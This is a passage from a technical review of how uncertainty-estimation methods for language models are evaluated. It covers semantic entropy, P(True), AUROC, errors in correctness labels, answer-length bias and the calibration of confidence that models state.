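In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on the openly available OPT models, ranging from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from CoQA, which supplies a paragraph containing the answer, and TriviaQA, which they had the models answer from memory. The largest model answered 82.3% of CoQA questions and 50.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and semantic entropy reached AUROCs of 0.77 on CoQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA.

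Much of this came from simply how many distinct meanings the sampled answers had. On TriviaQA, the ten sampled answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings, without computing entropy, gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the test in 2024 to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Their five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for P(True) with worked examples, and 0.687 for a correctness probe. Its average varied little between model families and sizes, from 0.78 to 0.81.

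Some of these questions normally come with a passage. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because models that had them made too few errors to study, and because they wanted to induce confabulations, the arbitrary wrong answers that semantic entropy is designed to detect. The 0.790 was therefore measured on questions set up to produce that kind of error, and it could be lower where models mostly fail in other ways.

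They also tested GPT-4 on short biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But when more than about a fifth of the claims were rejected, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with discrete semantic entropy.

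Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not designed to catch learned misconceptions, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies that a model tells because training rewarded them. Their test counts all three kinds of error, so they regard the AUROC as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

They infer that confabulations are a major share of all errors, because semantic entropy did better than a correctness probe, which can learn to spot errors of any kind. This is weak evidence, because with only 400 training questions per dataset, the probe could have done worse simply because it was a poor one.

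### Broader comparisons

Vashurin and colleagues compared nearly 30 methods across eleven tasks, including question answering, translation, summarisation and checking claims in biographies. For the question-answering and generation tasks, they mainly used two base models, Mistral 7B and the 12-billion-parameter Stable LM 2. No method was best in every case, and output length explained much of the difference. For outputs of one or two characters, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, sequence likelihood had a PRR of 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.64. For outputs of more than 210 characters, sequence likelihood had a PRR of 0.26 and semantic entropy 0.44.

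The degree score, one of the graph-based methods, was less affected by output length. Its PRR was 0.64 on the shortest outputs and 0.63 on the longest. The score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of sampled answers, including each answer paired with itself. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the ten sotorasib answers score 0.54.

Sequence likelihood requires no extra computation, and it was among the best methods overall for question answering with the base models. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many papers leave it out and compare new methods with weaker baselines, and they name Kuhn and colleagues as an example. Farquhar and colleagues also leave it out of their baselines. Some of semantic entropy's early advantage may therefore reflect the weakness of the methods it was compared with.

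P(True) was usually no better than random in the base models, perhaps, Vashurin and colleagues suggest, because models this small are not aware of the gaps in their knowledge. Size cannot be the whole explanation. In a comparison from June 2026, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, P(True) did very well on a model with only 4 billion parameters and no better than chance on one with 3 billion. These are some of their AUROCs for TriviaQA when the models gave an answer without reasoning first:

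| Model | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Degree score | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Testing only Qwen3 4B would favor P(True) or sequence likelihood, while testing only the Llama models would favor sampling. The questions in every row come from the same dataset, so the model matters at least as much as the method.

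Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval), using seven measures of performance. They also had the four small models write out their reasoning before answering. The degree score and the eigenvalue score $U$ ranked first when averaged over all results, both with and without the written reasoning.

That overall ranking counts one quantity twice. Two of its seven measures are the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate instead of accuracy. In the published results, the two areas add up to almost exactly 1. The AUROCs for individual tasks are therefore more informative than the ranking.

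With reasoning, the degree score beat semantic entropy by 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on trivia and by 0.06 to 0.14 on mathematics. The best method on mathematics was BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's own assessment of its answer. It beat the degree score by 0.04 to 0.07, reaching 0.93 on both Qwen models. On the programming problems, the degree score's AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.60. With only 164 problems, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so most are hard to distinguish from chance.

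Methods that compare samples by degree of similarity therefore have the best record on questions with short factual or numerical answers. On trivia, though, their lead over semantic entropy is small, and changing the model can make a larger difference.

### Which questions and models the evidence comes from

All four studies use TriviaQA. Their other questions are mostly short factual ones and school mathematics, where a reference answer makes grading easy. Most of the models have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the two broad comparisons mainly use models of 12 billion or fewer. The exceptions are GPT-4 on the 150 biographical claims, GPT-4o-mini in some of Vashurin and colleagues' tests, and DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model that Ou and colleagues tested without reasoning. None of the studies covers a leading model from 2026.

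On TriviaQA, the seven methods that Ou and colleagues applied to DeepSeek-V3 performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58. The degree score had an AUROC of 0.57. The methods did better on mathematics, where BSDetector reached 0.81 and the degree score 0.68. The weak TriviaQA results may arise because a stronger model gives the same answer more consistently, even when it is wrong, which leaves sampling methods with little variation to measure.

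Ou and colleagues are more hopeful, concluding that scaling up may make models more credible. Among the small models, the larger ones had lower average uncertainty and higher accuracy. But average uncertainty would also fall if a model became more consistent in its mistakes. Whether larger models deserve more trust depends on how well their scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The largest model's scores did this poorly on trivia.

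### From predicting errors to measuring knowledge

A high AUROC shows that a score predicts errors on the test questions, but researchers often infer more from it. For example, Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors that semantic entropy detects to a lack of knowledge, and say its success suggests that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had argued.

Kang and colleagues give the reasoning behind this view. A model that has to answer a question in an area where it lacks knowledge is more likely to make something up. Errors should therefore be common where epistemic uncertainty is high, and a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should detect them. They also express the connection formally, by splitting the model's expected error on a question $x$ into two parts:

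$$R(x) = R_{\text{Bayes}}(x) + R_{\text{excess}}(x).$$

The Bayes risk is the error that even a predictor that knew the true distribution over answers would make, and it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The excess risk is the remaining error, and it corresponds to epistemic uncertainty. The question about type 1 diabetes has one right answer, so its Bayes risk is zero. If a model outputs "insulin" 60% of the time, its 40% chance of error is all excess risk. For questions with one right answer, ranking by the chance of error is the same as ranking by epistemic uncertainty.

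This argument goes from epistemic uncertainty to errors. Someone who cites a high AUROC as evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty reverses the argument and needs several further premises. The labels must be accurate, and each question must have a single right answer, since otherwise answers can vary for reasons unrelated to ignorance.

The errors also have to come from missing knowledge. That is plausible when a question asks for a drug's target, but less plausible for an arithmetic word problem, where a model may have all the knowledge it needs and still make a multiplication error. The error counts as excess risk because a better model would avoid it, but it doesn't show that the model had failed to learn a fact. An AUROC on GSM8K is therefore evidence about how reliably a model calculates more than about the limits of its knowledge.

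The score must also reflect missing knowledge. The model that answers "cortisol" 99 times in 100 has an excess risk of at least 0.99 and a semantic entropy close to zero. A score can fail completely on such questions and still get a good AUROC if they are a small part of the test. Even with an AUROC of 0.79, the score ranks about a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order, and the AUROC does not show whether those failures are scattered at random or concentrated in shared misconceptions.

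The last premise is that the score tracks which questions the model can answer and not just what kind of questions they are. A model might get 90 of 100 science questions right and 50 of 100 history questions. A score of 0.1 for every science question and 0.5 for every history question then puts 4,500 of the 8,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the correct order, ties 3,400 and reverses 500, which gives an AUROC of 0.74.

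If the model has a 90% chance of answering each science question correctly and a 50% chance on each history question, this score describes its uncertainty exactly, and no score for the question could do better. But the model might instead always answer the same 90 science questions and 50 history questions correctly, and always get the others wrong. The score would then fail to separate these two groups within each subject, while a score that did separate them could reach an AUROC of 1. Both cases would produce the same table of scores and labels, and therefore the same AUROC of 0.74.

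## Errors in deciding which answers are correct

An AUROC depends on the correctness labels as much as on the uncertainty scores, and software usually assigns those labels. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 91% used an automatic correctness function, a procedure that marks each answer right or wrong. Only 23% of those papers checked the procedure against human judgement.

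### How answers get their labels

Word-overlap measures compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. The usual version of ROUGE-L is

$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{n+m},$$

where $L$ is the length of the longest shared word sequence, $n$ is the number of words in the answer and $m$ the number in the reference. Suppose the reference for the sotorasib question is "KRAS G12C". The wrong answer "KRAS G12D" shares one word of two and scores 0.5, which passes the common threshold of 0.3. A correct sentence containing "KRAS G12C" scores $4/(n+2)$, so it fails if it has twelve words or more. Raising the threshold enough to reject G12D would also reject correct sentences of only six words.

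Software can also introduce errors. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) point out that widely used code for BLEU, another overlap measure, returns zero if either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have only one or two words, so the answer "Paris" would score zero even if the reference answer were also "Paris".

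Embedding measures use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, then check how similar the lists are. They can match a paraphrase to the reference answer even when the two share no words. But texts on the same subject also tend to get similar numbers, so the wrong answer "KRAS G12D" could easily pass when the reference is "KRAS G12C", which differs by only one letter.

A model judge, such as the GPT-4 grader that Farquhar and colleagues used, can ignore extra words and detect a changed letter, but it relies on the reference answer. One TriviaQA question is what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat". A judge that followed this reference strictly would mark "wild cats" wrong. The question was among the 15 on which Ielanskyi and colleagues' judges disagreed most, and most of the 15 had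 obvious faults in the question or the reference.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared labellers' verdicts with human judgments. Four annotators checked each of 450 answers that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to questions from three datasets. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, agreed best with the annotators. The next best was a version of ROUGE-L that requires the answer to contain every word of the reference, in order, but ignores extra words. Most of the other overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly with the annotators, and their best thresholds varied between datasets.

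Annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and disregard their own knowledge. Comparing the labellers with the annotators therefore shows which labellers apply the references as people would, but not how often the references are wrong.

### Random errors

Santilli and colleagues analyse label errors by splitting up the pairs that AUROC compares, each of which has one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and $\beta$ the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right. Suppose that, within both the truly right answers and the truly wrong ones, label errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score.

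If both labels in a pair are accurate, the score orders the pair correctly with probability $A$, the true AUROC. If both are mistaken, the pair is the wrong way round, and the score appears to order it correctly with probability $1-A$. If only one is mistaken, the two answers are really both right or both wrong, so the order is a coin toss. Weighting each case by its frequency gives

$$A_{\text{obs}} = (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)A + \alpha\beta(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\alpha(1-\beta)+\beta(1-\alpha)\bigr],$$

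which simplifies to

$$A_{\text{obs}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove an equivalent relation for classifiers in general.

Now suppose the labeller flips each label with probability $p$, and the model has given equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Then $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal $p$, and the formula becomes

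$$A_{\text{obs}} = A(1-2p) + p.$$

With 10% noise in the correctness labels, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.78. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive this formula assuming balanced classes.

The loss can be much larger without this assumption. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, flipping 10% of the labels moves 90 right answers into the "wrong" group and 10 wrong answers into the "right" group. The "wrong" group then has 180 members, half of them mislabelled, so $\beta$ is 0.5 while $\alpha$ is only 0.01. The AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.67. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 96% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages. At that accuracy, the same noise would reduce an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.6.

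Random noise shrinks every score's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of methods stays the same if $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1 and there are enough questions. However, the noise makes the methods harder to tell apart. In the example with 900 right answers, a true difference of 0.04 between two methods would appear as 0.02.

### Errors that follow answer length

The coin-toss step fails if labelling errors depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. Answer length is the clearest example, because ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong and sequence likelihood tends to rate them as uncertain.

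Labelling errors that depend on answer length can make a worthless uncertainty score look better than a useful one. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with 50 long and 50 short in each group. A score that simply calls long answers uncertain has a true AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. If a labeller marks 40 of the 50 long right answers wrong and makes no other mistakes, the answers labelled right are 50 short and 10 long, and those labelled wrong are 50 short and 90 long. The length score's AUROC then rises to 0.74. Under the same labels, a useful score with a true AUROC of 0.70 and no connection to length would fall to 0.64.

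Santilli and colleagues prove that, in general, an AUROC comes out too high if the labeller tends to favour answers the score treats as confident, and too low if it tends to favour those the score treats as uncertain. The size of this shift differs between scores, so it can change their ranking no matter how many questions the test has. Length is only one possible cause. Rare words, for instance, could both make a model less sure of its wording and reduce overlap with the reference. Using the same model to compute the score and judge the answers could also cause such a bias.

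*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares random errors with worst-case ones. On balanced data, random errors on 10% of answers would lower an AUROC of 0.85 by 0.07. The same number of worst-case errors could shift an AUROC by up to about 0.2.

### How much the labeller changes the results

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions on four datasets and four models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function. Answer length, included as a baseline, did well under the overlap and embedding measures but came last under the model judges. Santilli and colleagues suspect that length bias inflated the rank of sequence likelihood in an earlier benchmark. Sequence likelihood also did well in a later benchmark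 by Vashurin and colleagues, which is less open to this objection because it used AlignScore.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L with a GPT-4o-mini judge for labeling answers as correct. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answering NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper describes this as a 45.9% drop, which comes from dividing by 0.584. Relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%.

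Semantic entropy changed less. Its average score over three datasets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is some reassurance about Kuhn and colleagues' early semantic entropy results, which relied on ROUGE-L.

The paper also reports that lengthening Mistral's answers to NQ-Open by duplicating sentences raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, although the repeated text added no information.

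The choice of labeller can also change a model's apparent accuracy without much effect on AUROC. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), replacing word overlap with a small Llama judge on 790 questions raised the share of answers labelled correct from 25.9% to 54.6%. The AUROC of one uncertainty score rose only from 0.571 to 0.599, a difference well within the margin of error.

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the labeller. For each method, they counted how often it ranked among the top three across combinations of model and dataset. They first used the average over several model judges, then picked the correctness function and settings that most favoured the method. These are some of the resulting shares:

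| Score | Average over judges | Most favourable labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |

Changing how the labels are chosen can move the method that scores an answer by its least likely token from rarely ranking in the top three to ranking there half the time. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has chosen labels this way, but a researcher who tried several labellers in good faith and kept the one with the clearest results could get a similar boost.

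Using automatic labellers that agree well with people reduces errors in the evaluation of uncertainty scores but doesn't eliminate them. Ilia and Aziz had people label four models' answers to sets of 100 questions, then compared seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic labels. On TriviaQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, stated confidence was the best score under human labels, with an AUROC of 0.92. Its average AUROC fell to 0.81 under the labellers that agreed well with people, where its average rank was between second and third, and to 0.70 under labellers with middling agreement, where it ranked about fourth.

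The scores with the highest AUROCs usually lost the most. Random labelling errors would also have this effect, since they shrink each AUROC in proportion to its distance from 0.5, but they would not systematically change the ranking. Some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance, because each set had only 100 answers. Ilia and Aziz also found that labellers with similar accuracy could produce quite different rankings, which they attribute to the labellers getting different answers wrong.

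### Answer length as a competitor

Length can predict errors even when the labels are good. *The Illusion of Progress* includes a test with five example answers in the prompt and labels from the model judge. These are the AUROCs averaged over three datasets:

| Score | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
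| Average length of sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread in length of sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral, the length of a single answer beat perplexity and came within 0.04 of semantic entropy. On Llama, the spread in length came within about 0.02 of semantic entropy, but measuring the spread requires several samples and is effectively a crude test of whether they agree.

In Ielanskyi and colleagues' comparison, too, answer length reached the top three more often than P(True) when judges labeled the answers. Santilli and colleagues found that length came last under judges, which seems to conflict with both results. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary, whereas the models in *The Illusion of Progress* often ignored requests to be brief.

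When the labels are accurate, length is a legitimate predictor of errors. A model may give a long, unfocused answer when it has not learned the fact, or add details to support an earlier mistake. Some questions also require longer answers, which leave more room for error regardless of what the model has learned. A score that predicts errors only slightly better than length does therefore provides little evidence that it measures anything more specific.

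### Remedies

#### Several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing the AUROC separately with each of several judges, varying the model and the prompt, and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging over four judges cut it by about half, and using more than ten helped little. A verdict takes only a few tokens, so all their judge calls together cost only about $40.

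Averaging AUROCs across judges makes the result more stable but doesn't undo the reduction caused by random labeling errors. Suppose five judges each mislabel a random 10% of a balanced set. If the true AUROC is 0.85, each judge's labels would give about 0.78, and so would the average. If the judges' errors were independent, taking a majority vote on each answer would leave fewer than 1% of the labels wrong and give an AUROC of about 0.84. Neither procedure corrects an error that most of the judges share, such as one caused by a faulty reference.

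Ilia and Aziz recommend having people label a small sample, then checking whether the human and automatic labels give similar AUROCs for the scores being compared. This can reveal a shared bias that a judge's overall accuracy would not show. The check has to be repeated for new tasks, models or scores.

#### Tasks with exact checks

Answers to some tasks can be checked without a judge or a similarity threshold. Ielanskyi and colleagues use BigCodeBench, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and COLLIE, where a text must follow explicit rules about its form. Amit and colleagues generate problems with one correct output, such as matrix multiplication, so they can label every entry in a long answer without error.

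Chen and colleagues argue that a method should have to pass tests of this kind before anyone trusts it on open-ended text. The tests are a sensible way to rule out labelling errors, but requiring them may be too strict, because a method could detect invented facts well and still miss bugs in code. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that different methods did best on different kinds of task. Amit and colleagues report that their ranking of confidence measures agreed much better with results on AIME, a mathematics competition, than with results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Success on tasks whose answers can be checked exactly is therefore limited evidence that a method will work on factual questions.

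#### Elo ratings

Papers often report large tables in which different methods win in different places. To summarise them, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrow the Elo system from chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two methods, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. The ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$ imply a probability that method $a$ beats method $b$:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}.$$

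A 400-point lead in rating corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning a game. The ratings allow comparisons between methods tested on only partly overlapping sets of tasks, and they make it harder to argue for a method from a few favourable results. But a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2, and the ratings depend on which tasks are included. Bias in the labels also biases the ratings. If most of the games used ROUGE-L to label answers, scores that track length would earn high ratings.

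Ielanskyi and colleagues also propose tests on unfamiliar or deliberately scrambled inputs, which avoid correctness labels altogether.

### What perfect labels leave open

With perfect labels, an AUROC would measure exactly how well a score predicts errors on the test questions, but it could still be high for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge of each question. Amit and colleagues' benchmark, which has exact labels, shows how this can happen. They distinguish an AUROC that pools the parts of all answers from one that compares only parts of the same answer. If a model multiplies small matrices well and large ones badly, a score that depended only on matrix size could get a high pooled AUROC, but it would not separate correct entries from incorrect ones within any one matrix.

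Even when every label is correct, AUROC can also penalise a score that accurately reports the model's belief, because such a score gives low uncertainty to a confident mistake like the cortisol answer. Chen and colleagues consider this objection and reply that a score must catch such errors to be useful for safety. That is a good reason to judge a warning system by AUROC, but AUROC then measures how well the score warns of errors, not how accurately it reports the model's belief.

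## Tests of the confidence that models state

Because users read a stated confidence as a probability, researchers have tested it, and its relative P(True), mainly for calibration.

### Early tests of self-assessment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger models gave the letters probabilities close to how often those options were right. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

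The same models were worse at judging answers they had written themselves. When they were given no examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Giving them 20 judged examples improved calibration more than it improved their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. The researchers called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and trained the model to predict the share that were right. The 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. With no further training it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on completing stories.

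P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. But that article would make the question easier for any model, so the rise doesn't show that P(IK) reflects what this particular model knows.

A better test used two models with 12 billion parameters each and different training data. Model A alone could answer 650 of the trivia questions, and model B alone could answer 826. These are the average predictions:

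| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

On each set, the model that could answer the questions gave the higher prediction, so P(IK) carries some information about the individual model. But the differences are only five to seven percentage points, which suggests that most of the prediction came from something the two models shared, such as an estimate of how hard each question is.

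In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own success. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Given only the questions, the two models were about equally good at predicting either model's results. In one comparison, their predictions of Llama's results were 77.6% and 78.2% accurate. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been at least as accurate. Because neither model beat this baseline, the measure may be too insensitive to detect an effect as small as the one Kadavath and colleagues found.

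In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer. They trained it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On test questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a constant confidence chosen on the training problems. On multiplication and division, it was 0.155, no better than the 0.153 for the constant confidence.

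The training targets limit what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. Each question's target was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, rather than whether it answered that question correctly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. They checked that simple cues, such as the size of the numbers, could not explain the results. Even so, a model that learned these targets perfectly would report only how hard each type of problem was for it.

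### Asking chat models for a percentage

Later work asked chat models for a number without training them to give one. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five models on trivia, science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared stated confidence with the majority share among ten samples. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4:

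| Questions | Agreement among samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

In the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and its confidence was the highest of the four probabilities. Listing alternatives helped a lot on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider other answers first.

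Better calibration did not always mean better error detection. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve was 0.865 with agreement and 0.793 with stated confidence. Part of this gap may come from higher accuracy, since the most common of ten answers is probably right more often than a single answer.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They tested five models on eight datasets, covering subjects that included mathematics, law and ethics. Most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, agreement among five samples had an average AUROC of 0.73 over five datasets, against 0.56 for a single stated confidence. The gap was widest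 on school mathematics, at 0.93 against 0.55. On professional law, the scores were 0.66 and 0.52, so neither method was much use.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their tests differed. Tian and colleagues mostly tested calibration. Xiong and colleagues also tested whether models stated lower confidence when their answers were wrong, and stated confidence performed worst on that test.

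### Calibration on one set of questions

In the table for GPT-4, the calibration error is about 15 times as large on TruthfulQA as on TriviaQA, although the model was asked in the same way on both. Calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the score, so neither figure describes GPT-4 in general.

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to a large group of answers, a share $w$ of them about science and the rest about history. If it is right on a fraction $a_s$ of the science answers and $a_h$ of the history answers, calibration on the whole group requires only that

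$$w\,a_s + (1-w)\,a_h = 0.7.$$

Suppose a model states 70% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of science questions and 50% of history questions right. On a test with equal numbers of each, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is underconfident by 20 points on science and overconfident by 20 points on history. If the next test has four science questions for every history question, the same model's accuracy rises to 82% and it looks underconfident overall.

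Matta and colleagues make the point with a more extreme subgroup, the questions a model gets wrong. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so any confidence above zero is too high. This proves less than it appears to, because nobody can identify those questions without knowing the outcomes, and even a well-calibrated forecaster who says 80% will be wrong one time in five. Grouping questions by subject or difficulty is fairer, since a user can often recognise both in advance.

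### Leading models on Humanity's Last Exam

Developers and researchers now commonly report calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The models give an answer and a confidence, and another model marks the answer (Scale AI, 2025). The reported error is a root mean square, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than an average would. In the first results, most models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, which Scale AI calls strong evidence of confabulation.

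The way the organisers chose the exam's questions accounts for some of the measured overconfidence. A question that needed an exact answer went on to human review only if several leading models had answered it wrongly, and only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this difficulty filter. For those models, the exam is therefore close to a set of questions they had already got wrong. A model that was perfectly calibrated on all the submissions would look badly overconfident on the ones that passed. Still, the questions are plainly difficult, and a model with good confidence estimates should have stated lower confidence on them.

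An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026. Several of those models have newer successors, so the figures describe the leading models of early 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
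| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |

The last column follows from the other two. The calibration error is a root mean square, so it is never smaller than the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model's average confidence therefore can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error.

A lower calibration error does not necessarily mean that a model judges itself better. Gemini's error is 33 points below Llama's, but its accuracy is 40 points higher. If Gemini had stated 89% confidence on every question, its error would have been about 43, lower than its actual error of 50. The same constant would have given Claude Opus 4.6 an error of about 55, higher than its actual 46. Claude's lower average confidence is therefore an improvement on that constant, while Gemini's result shows no sign of one.

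Faulty reference answers also inflate these errors. The article reports an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that about 30% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If 30% were wrong, a model that answered all of those questions correctly with full confidence would appear overconfident by 30 percentage points.

### Feedback training and reasoning

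Training on human feedback tends to make a model's probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues found that their feedback-trained models looked badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The training therefore seems to have exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. Tian and colleagues found that feedback training generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. Asking models to state their confidence partly corrected this in several chat models.

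Matta and colleagues report that AUROC fell to chance after feedback training, and this drop is harder to repair by rescaling. But their baseline figures match those they give elsewhere for a Llama model already tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison seems to show the effect of further tuning and provides little evidence about the step from a base model to a chat model.

Developers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to do this on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed the model's accuracy. In other domains, it followed how concentrated the model's answers were, whether or not they were right. A trained model may therefore state roughly the confidence that sampling its answers would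 have shown, including confidence in mistakes it makes consistently.

Step-by-step reasoning can improve calibration while making the confidence useless for finding errors. When GPT-4 answered school mathematics problems directly in Xiong and colleagues' tests, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81. When it reasoned step by step, it got 93.6% of the problems right and gave every answer 100% confidence. Its calibration error fell to 0.064, but its AUROC fell to 0.5 because every answer had the same confidence.

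Tian and colleagues concluded that reasoning did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. When Matta and colleagues estimated confidence from agreement among samples, prompting an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step reduced the calibration error from 0.27 to 0.21.

### Whether the confidences fit together

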